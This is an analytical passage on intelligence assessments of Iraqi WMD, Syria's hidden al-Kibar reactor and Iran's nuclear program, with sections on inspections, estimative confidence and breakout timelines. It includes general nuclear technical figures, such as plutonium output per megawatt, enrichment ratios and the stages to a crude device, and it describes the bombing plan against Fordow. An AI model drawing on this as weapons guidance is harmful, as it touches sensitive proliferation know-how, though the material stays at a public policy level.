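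In 12 years, the agencies did not produce a single analysis of the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons. It would have been hard to guess. He wanted the UN to lift its sanctions but also wanted to look strong to his enemies, so he got rid of the weapons and went on obstructing the inspectors. His own generals were surprised in December 2002 when he told them that Iraq had none. Before the war, one informant had said that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because that would be like suicide in the Middle East. Several others said there were none, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

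### What inspectors found at the suspect sites

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and stayed until shortly before the invasion. They worked for two organizations, the IAEA and a UN commission under Hans Blix that looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003) reports that Blix's teams carried out more than 730 inspections at 411 sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* counts 750 inspections at 550 sites for the two organizations combined. These counts are hard to reconcile, but both show that inspectors visited hundreds of sites. They found no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

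The sites that intelligence agencies recommended are the more informative test, since these should have been the most promising. The Associated Press (2010) reported Blix as saying that his inspectors checked about three dozen of them shortly before the invasion. In an interview published by the IAEA, he said that only three of the tips had led to anything: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket parts and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. (In a PBS interview, his third example was a dump of ordinary ammunition.) So fewer than one tip in ten led to anything, and none led to an actual weapon. Blix remembered wondering what the rest of the tips were like if these were the best.

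British tips to inspectors did no better. The Butler review learned that Britain had used about 30 pieces of intelligence to suggest 19 sites, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a later official British investigation. Inspectors visited seven of them, partly examined another and searched one with ground-penetrating radar. The Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*, from early 2003, compared public intelligence reports with UN records and found that inspectors had already been to 13 major "facilities of concern" and reported no sign of renewed weapons work at any.

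People who still suspected Iraq could reply that it might have emptied the sites before inspectors arrived. Powell showed satellite images to the Security Council and said they proved this had happened. Blix answered, in remarks quoted in Green Left's *IRAQ*, that the two pictures of the site were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could have been routine. He said he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew when inspectors were coming.

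Blix had long suspected that Iraq was hiding something, most likely anthrax, and did not claim at the time to have cleared the country. In his final report he wrote that inspectors had made little progress in resolving the gaps in Iraq's accounts. In DW's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq*, he recalled insisting that "unaccounted for" was not the same as "existing". In a 2004 statement on the Carnegie Endowment's website, he argued that with more time inspectors could have visited every site on the agencies' lists. At the rate they were going, they probably could have, but this might not have convinced anyone who believed in mobile laboratories, which would have had no fixed location to inspect.

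### Did political pressure shape the estimate?

The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any judgment. The analysts it interviewed all said they had believed what they wrote. But the commission thought the expectation of war had made analysts readier to assume the worst and accept dubious reports. However, President Bush had not authorized it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, as the commission acknowledged in a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

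Critics found the commission's conclusion hard to reconcile with its own evidence. The Carnegie Endowment pointed to the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions after raising doubts. One was accused of "making waves" after telling his managers that Curveball was lying. The other had pushed for a reassessment of Iraq's chemical program. Both men spoke up in late 2003, after the invasion, so their treatment is good evidence that CIA managers resisted admitting a mistake, but weaker evidence that anyone had dictated the estimate a year earlier.

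*Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), from the Philadelphia think tank FPRI, describes a subtler kind of influence. Leaders who use intelligence to win a public argument want firm conclusions, which agencies then find hard to take back. The public version of the Iraq estimate fits this description. In the classified text that Congress received, the agencies wrote "We judge that" Iraq had continued its weapons programs and admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out both the phrase and the admission, so it sounded more confident. The White House had asked for a public paper in May 2002, months before there was a classified estimate to base it on. The WMD Commission blamed the lost caveats on clumsy attempts to make the two documents match.

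Policymakers may also have relied on the agencies too much. A review published by the CIA argued that they had deferred to the weapons analysis, which was wrong, and paid little attention to the analysis of what Iraq would be like after Saddam, which was right. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) summarizes a stronger argument by Paul Pillar, the former CIA official who wrote about Al-Shifa. He argued that the estimate undercut the case for war, because the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to use his weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless the United States invaded. The estimate supports that reading, but the agencies had low confidence in their judgments about when Saddam would use or share his weapons.

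The evidence suggests that analysts who expected a war, and whose managers preferred agreement, had little reason to look for flaws in a conclusion they already believed. It does not show that officials ordered analysts to find weapons.

### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better analysis would have made the judgments about Iraq less certain but not fundamentally different. Iraq had used chemical weapons, lied about its programs and obstructed inspectors for years, so a careful analyst would still have suspected it was hiding something.

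This seems right for chemical and biological weapons. Without the trucks and Curveball, the agencies would probably have kept their earlier view that Iraq might have some old stocks and could restart production quickly. Even the WMD Commission considered that view a reasonable hypothesis.

Jervis's argument is less convincing for the nuclear program. The commission thought that analysts who assessed the tubes fairly should have concluded they were for rockets, and without the tubes the CIA and DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was restarting the program. The remaining evidence mostly concerned dual-use machinery and Iraq bringing its former nuclear scientists back together. Better analysis might have brought most agencies close to the State Department's dissent.

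Jervis also doubts that better intelligence would have led to a better policy. Later testimony by Tony Blair, the British prime minister at the time, gives this view some support. The Associated Press reported that he told the Iraq Inquiry that invading was right even if there was only a "possibility" that Saddam could develop such weapons. But lower certainty matters more when choosing targets than when deciding whether to invade, because someone who only suspects that Iraq kept some old nerve gas somewhere doesn't know which depot to bomb.

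### Operation Desert Fox

In December 1998, after UN inspectors reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Their targets included missile factories and suspected biological weapons facilities, as well as air defenses, command centers and security forces.

In the 2002 estimate, the agencies reported that Iraq had largely rebuilt the "missile and biological weapons facilities" damaged in Desert Fox. They were right about the repairs and the missile program. In 2003, investigators confirmed that Iraq had been developing missiles that broke the UN limit. But the agencies were wrong to describe some of the sites as biological weapons facilities. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's ambitions for a large-scale biological weapons program had effectively ended in 1996, when UN inspectors supervised the destruction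 of its main plant, Al-Hakam. It found no direct evidence of later biological work for military purposes.

The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. During that time the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own inside Iraq reporting on these programs. If the United States had responded to the 2002 estimate with more air strikes instead of an invasion, it would probably have destroyed some ordinary depots and factories and still believed the weapons were somewhere else.

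## How was Syria's hidden reactor identified, and what was missed?

Four years after the invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies were studying a plain, boxy building in the Syrian desert at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. It turned out to be a nuclear reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it early on 6 September 2007. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied that it was a reactor, and Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

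Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let IAEA inspectors in. In September 2026 the IAEA reported that Syria had been building a reactor at the site. It also reported that about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it finished reactor fuel, had stayed hidden for years after the raid.

### An unexplained building

In the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, on 24 April 2008, US officials described how they had identified the reactor. In 2001, US intelligence agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. This helped them make sense of older reports, and they concluded that the cooperation had probably begun by 1997. By 2003 they judged that it was probably nuclear, because senior staff from Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium, had visited Syria several times. But they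 did not know what the two countries were working on, or where.

In 2005 analysts received indications of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building they could not identify. In the only good older image, the building already looked complete from the outside. It had no heavy power supply, no large ventilation system and no visible cooling system, so nothing about it suggested a reactor.

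*U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* (Crail, 2008) points out that the CIA's public reports to Congress from these years do not mention North Korea as a possible source of Syria's nuclear technology. In the 2004 report, the CIA worried instead that Syria had bought from A. Q. Khan's network. The agencies may have left North Korea out to protect their sources. If they did think Khan was the more likely supplier, they would have been looking for centrifuges, which he sold.

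Israel knew even less. Amos Yadlin, who headed its military intelligence in 2006, said in an August 2026 interview that Israel knew "5 or 6 out of 100" about Syria's nuclear activity that year. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), which quotes the interview, gives one reason the project was hard to detect. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman wrote that Mohammed Suleiman, the general in charge, distrusted electronic communications and that he sent sensitive messages on paper, sealed with wax, by motorcycle courier. Suleiman also kept the project secret even from senior Syrian officers, according to Bergman.

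### Matching the photographs

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building at various stages of construction. They plainly showed a reactor, but analysts still had to establish that it was in this building, since a picture of a reactor vessel could have been taken anywhere.

They began with the outside. The windows, doors and holes in the walls in the ground-level photographs all matched those in the satellite images.

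The interior was harder because satellites can't see it. Analysts looked for features that continued from one photograph to the next. They started from a picture of a crawlspace near the reactor and used other pictures to trace a path to a wall, then to a window, and along a ventilation duct that went out through the window. The satellite image showed a duct coming out of a window in the same place.

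The photographs also showed that the building had looked ordinary because Syria had added thin outer walls and a light roof. Some were taken before that, and in those the reactor hall had much the same outline as the one at Yongbyon. Satellites had taken no good picture of the building at that stage, so analysts could not have discovered the disguise from their own archive.

Inside, the tubes for control rods and fuel formed a pattern like the one at Yongbyon. The reactor used graphite to slow neutrons and carbon dioxide to carry away heat. The officials said only North Korea had built this type in the past 35 years.

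Once analysts knew the building was a reactor, they could recognize its pipes as a cooling system. Pipes ran up a canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, and another pipe took water back to the river. An oil-fired power plant might also need cooling water, but the site had no turbines or fuel storage. It had no irrigation pipes either.

The agencies checked the photographs far better than they had checked the claims of Curveball, the informant who invented Iraq's mobile laboratories. They could compare the photographs with their own images, so they did not have to trust the supplier. When Syria blew up the ruins on 10 October 2007, after the raid, the heaviest concrete survived, including the reactor vessel and the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers. It stood where the photographs implied it should. A skilled forger with a satellite picture might have got the windows right,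 but could not have known what the demolition would expose.

### Where the photographs came from

The anonymous officials at the briefing would say only that the United States had "acquired" the photographs. Al Majalla retells two published accounts of Israeli operations but names no participant as a source for either.

The better-known account is David Makovsky's, published in The New Yorker in 2012. He wrote that Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in early March 2007, while he was at an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour, they copied the contents of his computer, including pictures from inside the reactor building. The Mossad's chief, Meir Dagan, took the material to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert on 8 March.

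In the other account, Michael Bar-Zohar and Nissim Mishal describe agents entering a London hotel room in July 2007 and planting spyware on a senior Syrian official's laptop. If that date is right, the operation came too late to be the source of the photographs the United States already had that spring, though it could have added to them.

Yadlin's interview supports the Vienna story in outline. He said on the record that Israel got high-quality intelligence and interior pictures from "an operation with a Syrian scientist", but he did not name the scientist or the city. If Makovsky is right, Suleiman's precautions with envelopes and couriers failed because an official kept photographs of the reactor on a computer at home.

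US officials said they had exchanged intelligence on the reactor with their partners but had not given Israel the kind of information needed to target it.

### Sure of the reactor, unsure about the weapon

The agencies gave President Bush four conclusions, each with its own confidence level.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | The photographs and satellite images |
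| North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of contacts and visits |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | Its design, and a cargo from North Korea in 2006 |
| The reactor was meant for a weapons program | Low | No other plausible purpose, but no other parts of a program |

The third rating rose after the raid, partly because a high-level North Korean delegation soon arrived in Syria. The fourth did not change.

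The agencies had found no reprocessing plant near al-Kibar to separate the plutonium, no source of fuel and no work on a warhead. When a reporter suggested that the reactor made no sense without reprocessing, one of the officials agreed.

Syria might have planned to send the spent fuel abroad. The agencies considered whether the reactor was meant for North Korea, but concluded that it was for Syria and that North Korea was involved for the money. An Israeli adviser told The Guardian in June 2008 that Iran was to receive some of the plutonium, but in its briefing the Bush administration had not named Iran as a partner.

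An op-ed in the Los Angeles Times, *Cloak and stagger*, called the low rating a "bizarre conclusion" given so much evidence about the reactor. The officials insisted that the rating described only how much evidence they had. They said they reported this way because of "previous experience", presumably Iraq, where analysts had treated a plausible story about aluminum tubes as evidence of a nuclear program. Reporting the four conclusions separately was an improvement because it showed Bush which one was weak.

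Olmert asked Bush to bomb the reactor, and Bush declined. Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said that it had a weapons program. The low rating therefore helped rule out an American strike, although the officials had not meant it to express doubt. The administration preferred to expose the reactor and combine diplomacy with the threat of force until Syria dismantled it.

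That plan did not require proof of what the plutonium was for. Syria had to give the IAEA design information on any nuclear facility well before starting construction, so building the reactor in secret was a violation whatever its purpose.

Israel had much the same evidence but set a lower threshold for acting. According to Yadlin, its leaders asked whether the building was a reactor for military purposes, when it would start, and how Assad would react to an attack. They regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to Israel's existence, so they were willing to act if the building was probably a military reactor. Israeli military intelligence thought it had about two months before the reactor started. US officials thought the reactor could start at any time once Syria finished the pump house in early August, although they expected weeks or months of testing. Crail noted that nobody had found any fuel,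 which was a weakness in this timetable.

### Denials and inspections

The US government said nothing in public for more than seven months because officials feared that publicity would push Assad to retaliate against Israel. During that time outsiders had very little evidence. The IAEA studied satellite images in October 2007 and could not reach a conclusion. When word of the photographs reached the press in April 2008, Arms Control Wonk's *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded, "Well, finally, some evidence."

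Assad called the site an unused military position. The Associated Press (2008) quoted him asking whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site in open desert, visible to satellites and without anti-aircraft guns. But guns and fences would have attracted attention. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, in *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, describe reducing visible security as a common way to hide a sensitive site.

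IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008. By then Syria had removed much of the equipment and buried the rest. Syria told them that the building had been related to missiles and then refused to let them return. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) goes through Syria's explanations:

- Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant 5 kilometers away. Before the raid they had no connection to that plant. They fed the destroyed building, and Syria laid the pipe to the treatment plant afterward.
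- Syria said the area lacked enough electricity for a reactor. Inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running.
- Syria said that uranium particles in the soil came from Israel's missiles. The IAEA thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution.
- Syria said it had bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, for hospital treatment rooms. The shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the raid.

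The building was also the right size for a reactor like Yongbyon's, with a thermal power of about 25 megawatts, and the pumps could have cooled one. Some of this evidence came from governments that had accused Syria, but the IAEA checked it against commercial images, a radar image it had bought and samples its inspectors had taken. It concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. The IAEA's board then declared Syria in breach of its obligations and referred it to the UN Security Council.

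Some of the physical evidence was inconclusive. The graphite particles were too small to test for reactor-grade purity, and the stainless steel had other uses. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) disputes the IAEA's reading of the water system, arguing among other things that the pump house had no visible reserve, so a power failure could have caused a meltdown. This might mean the building was not a reactor, or only that Syria was building an unsafe one.

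Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA in 2008, also criticized the governments that had known about the reactor for withholding the information, and Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could establish the facts. An inspection before the raid would have produced better evidence and might have led inspectors to the fuel. But requesting one would have warned Assad, who could have refused entry while his engineers finished the reactor.

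### What inspectors found after Assad

In 2024, shortly before he lost power, Assad let inspectors take samples at three other sites that the IAEA had long suspected were connected to al-Kibar. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained uranium from human activity. According to Al Majalla, the particles came from one site, and some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The findings suggested that someone had processed uranium there, but did not show how much or where it had gone.

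On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, went there in August with a team of inspectors. He said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, reported that 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and that Syria had made the reactor's fuel at its own plant. Zappei (2026), in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*, reported that the other 18 tonnes was scrap and waste. At al-Kibar itself, excavators uncovered cooling structures that the IAEA judged consistent with a reactor's.

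Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) gives the IAEA's account of the three related sites. One was for converting uranium or making fuel. The other two were for temporarily storing construction material, and Syria had also intended one of them for "planned reprocessing activities".

These findings settle what the building was for, since a missile facility would not need 55 tonnes of reactor fuel. In his first article, Murphy wrote that the IAEA had confirmed a reactor under construction, but in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) he wrote that it had confirmed a reactor was "very likely". The difference matters little, because the IAEA also listed the reactor among the facilities that Syria should have declared, and Syria has now supplied design information for it. On 9 September the board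 ended its finding of non-compliance, with no member objecting.

Syria's intentions are less clear. Grossi called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for nuclear weapons, but added that "intentions cannot be judged". A reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat output. Running at 25 megawatts for 300 days a year, it would make 6 to 7 kilograms annually, slightly less than the 8 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb.

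The weapons judgment received a low rating in 2008 because of gaps in the evidence on fuel, reprocessing and work on a warhead. The IAEA has since filled the gap on fuel and part of the gap on reprocessing, where it found plans but has not reported a working plant. There is still no public evidence of work on a warhead. An analyst today would have good reason to rate the judgment above low, though probably not high.

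### The fuel

At the time of the raid, nobody had confirmed where the fuel was. Yadlin said the Israeli planners concentrated on the main building because any uranium in Syria would lose its value once the reactor was gone. He was largely right. Natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb, and as far as anyone knows Syria never built another reactor, so finding the uranium is much less urgent than finding the enriched uranium now missing in Iran.

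But Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, told Liechtenstein that a covert program could still use metal fuel of this kind to make plutonium. Syria could also have sold or given the fuel to a country with a suitable reactor. The 73 tonnes were outside safeguards throughout the civil war that began in 2011, and the IAEA could not count or monitor them.

At the 2008 briefing, US officials showed a photograph of a North Korean with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in front of a car with Syrian license plates. They used it to prove that the two countries were cooperating. The North Korean ran the plant at Yongbyon that makes reactor fuel, which in hindsight suggests that Syria was getting help to make its own.

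Several agencies and analysts later suspected that Syria had hidden uranium. In *Satellite Image Shows Suspected Uranium Conversion Plant in Syria* (February 2011), Albright and Brannan examined a compound at Marj as-Sultan, near Damascus, that a German newspaper had linked to al-Kibar. In *Assad's Uranium Inventory* (2013), Hibbs wrote that an unnamed contact had told him Israel and Western governments were worried about 50 tonnes of uranium in Syria. His sources placed it near Damascus but would not say exactly where. Hibbs doubted that anyone looking for the uranium had ever seen it.

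Their figure was very close to the 55 tonnes in the fuel rods, but it may not have come from a source in Syria. The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of fuel, so anyone who knew that al-Kibar was a copy of it could have reached the same figure.

In January 2015 Der Spiegel reported, based on documents it held, that Western intelligence agencies believed Syria had stored about 8,000 fuel rods at a secret underground site and had very likely built a new reactor or an enrichment plant there. The site was near Qusayr, close to the Lebanese border. Nuclear specialists were skeptical, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Experts cast doubt on Spiegel claim of Syrian nuclear facility*. Albright and colleagues checked commercial satellite images and could confirm the buildings and the power line but nothing nuclear. They urged the IAEA to inspect the site. Albright and Faragasso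 (2024) wrote in *Al Qusayr Destroyed* that Israel had reportedly bombed it.

Inspectors found the uranium outside Damascus, not at Qusayr, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time*. Syria may have moved the rods after 2015, or the agencies may have been right that the rods existed but wrong about their location. No evidence has appeared of a second reactor or an enrichment plant, the more alarming part of the story.

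By about 2024, however, Israel seems to have been watching the right place. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed US and Israeli officials, describes a facility called "Site 99" that Israel had monitored closely for two years. Two Israeli officials said that Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the al-Kibar project there, and that soon after he fell, Israel bombed the entrances to keep people out. US and Israeli officials discussed the site for more than a year before bringing in the IAEA.

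Site 99 is probably the store that Grossi visited, though no official has publicly confirmed this. Axios dated Syria's agreement with the IAEA to about three weeks before 10 August, which fits the letter of 17 July. In 2023 the Alma Center, an Israeli research group, identified a missile site called "Project 99" between Homs and Hama. The center said in *Syria* (2026) that it could not tell whether this was Site 99.

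If they are the same place, the officials were right about the location but wrong, or at least incomplete, about the contents. A US official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, and "leftovers" from the reactor project. Yellowcake needs a lot of processing before it can fuel a reactor of this kind, but most of what inspectors found was already in clad fuel rods.

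Israel also came close to misreading activity at the site. In the summer of 2026 it detected movement nearby and suspected that the new Syrian government was trying to get at the uranium, perhaps with Turkey's help. Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb the site again, though a US official said Israel was never close to doing so. The United States asked Israel to hold off, and within weeks Syria had invited the inspectors in. Another strike could have buried the uranium before anyone had counted it.

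The remaining questions are mostly historical. Sonia Farrey, speaking for Britain at the September board meeting, said in *Syria* (2026) that her government still wanted to hear about the material's origin. The IAEA also has not established when Syria made the rods, which matters for judging the timing of Israel's strike. If they were ready by August 2007, the reactor might have started within weeks, as Israel feared, but if the plant was still making them, there was more time for Bush's diplomacy than either government realized.

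## How well did the United States and Israel know Iran's program before June 2025?

The United States and Israel knew Iran's main enrichment plants very well, but they disagreed about what Iran meant to do with them. Inspectors had visited the plants regularly for years before the strikes, and American and Israeli intelligence had studied them from outside. At al-Kibar, by contrast, inspectors first saw the site nine months after Israel bombed it.

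Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025. It bombed enrichment plants and also tried to damage Iran's ability to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. According to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, Israel killed an estimated 14 nuclear scientists and struck several sites that might have been useful for weapons work. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, the three main sites for making and storing Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The two countries began attacking again on 28 February 2026, partly to deny Iran the use of that uranium.

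### What inspectors could and could not see

Natanz had two enrichment plants and Fordow had a third, inside a mountain. Isfahan had plants that converted uranium from one chemical form to another and made reactor fuel. It also had a tunnel complex where Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Grossi, the IAEA's head, visited Natanz and Fordow in November 2024 and told his board that their enrichment plants were under safeguards and regular inspection (IAEA, 2024). Inspectors knew these plants well enough to report Iran's stock of enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, though part of that figure was an estimate from operating records.

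Inspectors knew much less about what Iran was doing elsewhere. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes three kinds of access that Iran ended in February 2021:

- Iran stopped telling the IAEA about new plants as soon as it decided to build them. An older rule had required notice only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA says Iran is legally bound by the newer rule, and that no other country with significant nuclear activities and this type of safeguards agreement ignores it.
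- Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places.
- Iran shut inspectors out of the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges.

After that, the IAEA could still track the uranium in the declared plants, but it could not count the centrifuges Iran was making or expect early warning of a new building to house them.

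This was a serious gap because US intelligence had judged in 2007 that Iran would probably make bomb-grade uranium at covert sites. The Congressional Research Service's explanation was that the IAEA would almost certainly notice an attempt at a known plant. It also recorded that US and IAEA officials were confident, both before and after the 2015 nuclear deal took effect, that they could detect an attempt at a secret site too. That confidence is harder to justify after 2021, when inspectors lost the ability to monitor the workshops that would supply such a site.

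### Fifteen years of studying Fordow

Four days after the US strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how the military had studied Fordow. The transcript is in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025).

In 2009, an officer from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specializes in deeply buried targets, saw photographs and secret intelligence about a big construction project in the mountains of Iran. A colleague soon joined him, and they studied the site for more than 15 years, including its geology, the excavated rock, the origin of the building materials, the ventilation shafts, the electrical systems, and the equipment going in and out. They realized that the United States had no bomb that could destroy the plant, so they worked with industry to develop one, the 30,000-pound GBU-57.

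Their work also shaped the attack. The planners chose to strike through two ventilation shafts and assigned six bombs to each. The first bomb was to knock off a concrete cap, the next four were to fall down the open shaft and explode in the underground halls, and the sixth was a spare. Each bomb had its own impact angle, heading and fuse delay. Iran had poured the caps only in the days before the strike, but Caine said the planners knew their dimensions, so somebody was still watching the site closely. Iran had evidently also realized that the shafts were a weak point.

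Caine was praising his own side, and he spoke right after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had attacked the press for reporting a leaked damage assessment. Outsiders cannot check most of what he said, but much of it is believable because a satellite can photograph shafts, caps and heaps of rock.

Planners knew the layout of the plant but could not be certain what the bombs would do to it. Fortune (2025) reported that intelligence officials had warned before the strike that the underground structure might survive. Caine said the military's understanding of the damage inside came mostly from modeling.

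### Had Iran decided to build a bomb?

Caine also said the two officers had known from the first days what Fordow was for, because nobody puts centrifuges in a bunker under a mountain for a peaceful purpose. He called the plant part of a "covert nuclear weapons program". US intelligence agencies had told Congress three months earlier that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

The depth of the plant is weaker evidence than Caine suggested. It shows that Iran expected somebody to bomb it, a reasonable fear after Osirak for any government in the region with a nuclear plant. The uranium is better evidence. In a late 2024 assessment quoted in USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*, the agencies judged that Iran had far more uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent than its stated uses required. But they thought that Iran's leaders valued the ability to make weapons-grade uranium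 quickly because it made their threats to build a bomb more credible. On this reading, Iran had not decided to build a bomb but wanted others to know that it could. American diplomats had drawn the same distinction about Iraq in 1980, between the option to build a bomb and a decision to build one.

*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared* (Gabbard, 2025) contains the main US judgment. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate on 25 March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She warned that Iranians had begun to discuss nuclear weapons in public, breaking a decades-old taboo, and that this had probably emboldened the officials who wanted a bomb. She also warned that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was larger than any country without nuclear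 weapons had ever had. The agencies' written assessment, quoted in *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast, 2025), added that pressure on Khamenei had probably built.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was a little less definite in May, in Kruse (2025), *2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment*. *What is the Shelf Life of Intel Reports?*, by the blogger cdrsalamander, reproduces what appears to be its passage on Iran. According to that passage, Iran's leaders "probably have not decided" to restart the program, but since April they had threatened to reconsider if anyone attacked their nuclear sites. US intelligence standards define "probably" as a 55 to 80 percent chance, so if the DIA used the word in that sense, it was allowing at least a 20 percent chance that Iran had already decided to restart it.

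When the bombing began, however, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed that Iran had taken new steps in recent months to turn its enriched uranium into weapons.

There is little public evidence for this claim. *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that Sanjarian, a site from Iran's old weapons program, had recently shown signs of reactivation. The institute, which David Albright heads, also reported in *New Construction Identified at Taleghan 2* that Iran was putting up auxiliary buildings at another former weapons site just before the war. This activity is suspicious, but like the tanker trucks at Iraq's ammunition depots, it doesn't prove there was a weapons program.

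The IAEA's findings were more about whether Iran had been honest about its nuclear work than about what it planned to do. On 31 May 2025 the agency reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at several places and might still have undeclared material. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify "that there has been no diversion of nuclear material".

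Iran replied in an *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirmed that its program was peaceful. But inspectors who cannot see everything may miss a diversion. Nor did the board's finding prove that Iran had diverted something, an inference Blix had warned against in Iraq. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) noted in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the IAEA had been investigating undeclared Iranian nuclear work for over two decades, so much of the dispute was old. The findings gave good reason to distrust Iran's declarations but did not show that it had started new weapons work in 2025.

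The American and Israeli positions conflict less than they seem to. The United States was mainly judging whether Khamenei had ordered a bomb, while Israel was claiming that work had begun. Scientists can do a good deal of preparatory work before anyone gives that order. The two governments also differed over how much risk to accept, as they had over Syria. According to PISM, US intelligence thought Iran was satisfied with being on the threshold of a weapon, while Israel saw that as a growing threat to its existence.

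On the public evidence, the US judgment that there had been no decision is the better supported of the two, but it could quickly go out of date. Even if agencies knew in March that Khamenei had not given the order, he could have changed his mind by June, and outsiders might not have found out at once. The Institute for Science and International Security warned that Western and Israeli agencies were so overstretched that they might miss the quiet beginnings of weapons work.

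The same kind of disagreement arose within the US government during the 2026 war. In written testimony that March, Gabbard said Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes. According to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026), she left this out when she spoke. She said she was short of time, and Senator Mark Warner accused her of skipping the parts that contradicted the president.

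### A week, six months or a year

Officials and analysts often say how long Iran would need to get "a bomb", and their figures range from a few days to more than a year. Much of the difference arises because they are timing different things.

The shortest time estimates cover only uranium enrichment. "Breakout" usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb to weapons grade. The DIA passage from May 2025 puts this at "probably less than one week".

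It was so short because Iran had already done most of the enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant could keep all seven, it would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, and then only about four more to reach 90 percent. Real centrifuges lose some of the uranium-235, but the last step is still a very small part of the work.

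A longer estimate adds the time to make an explosive device, which requires turning the uranium gas into metal, shaping it, and surrounding it with explosives that compress it evenly. Stricker's *What Steps Must Iran Take to Construct Nuclear Weapons?*, published by a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, estimates that enrichment takes days but a crude device takes about six months. The Congressional Research Service says US estimates include both enrichment and the remaining steps to a device suitable for a test explosion.

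A weapon that Iran could deliver by missile would take longer still. It has to be small and light enough to fit on the missile and tough enough to survive the flight, neither of which matters much for a test device. None of the prewar figures in the table below clearly includes this work.

| What the estimate covers | Time | Whose estimate, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium for one bomb | 2 to 3 months | US officials, before the 2015 deal |
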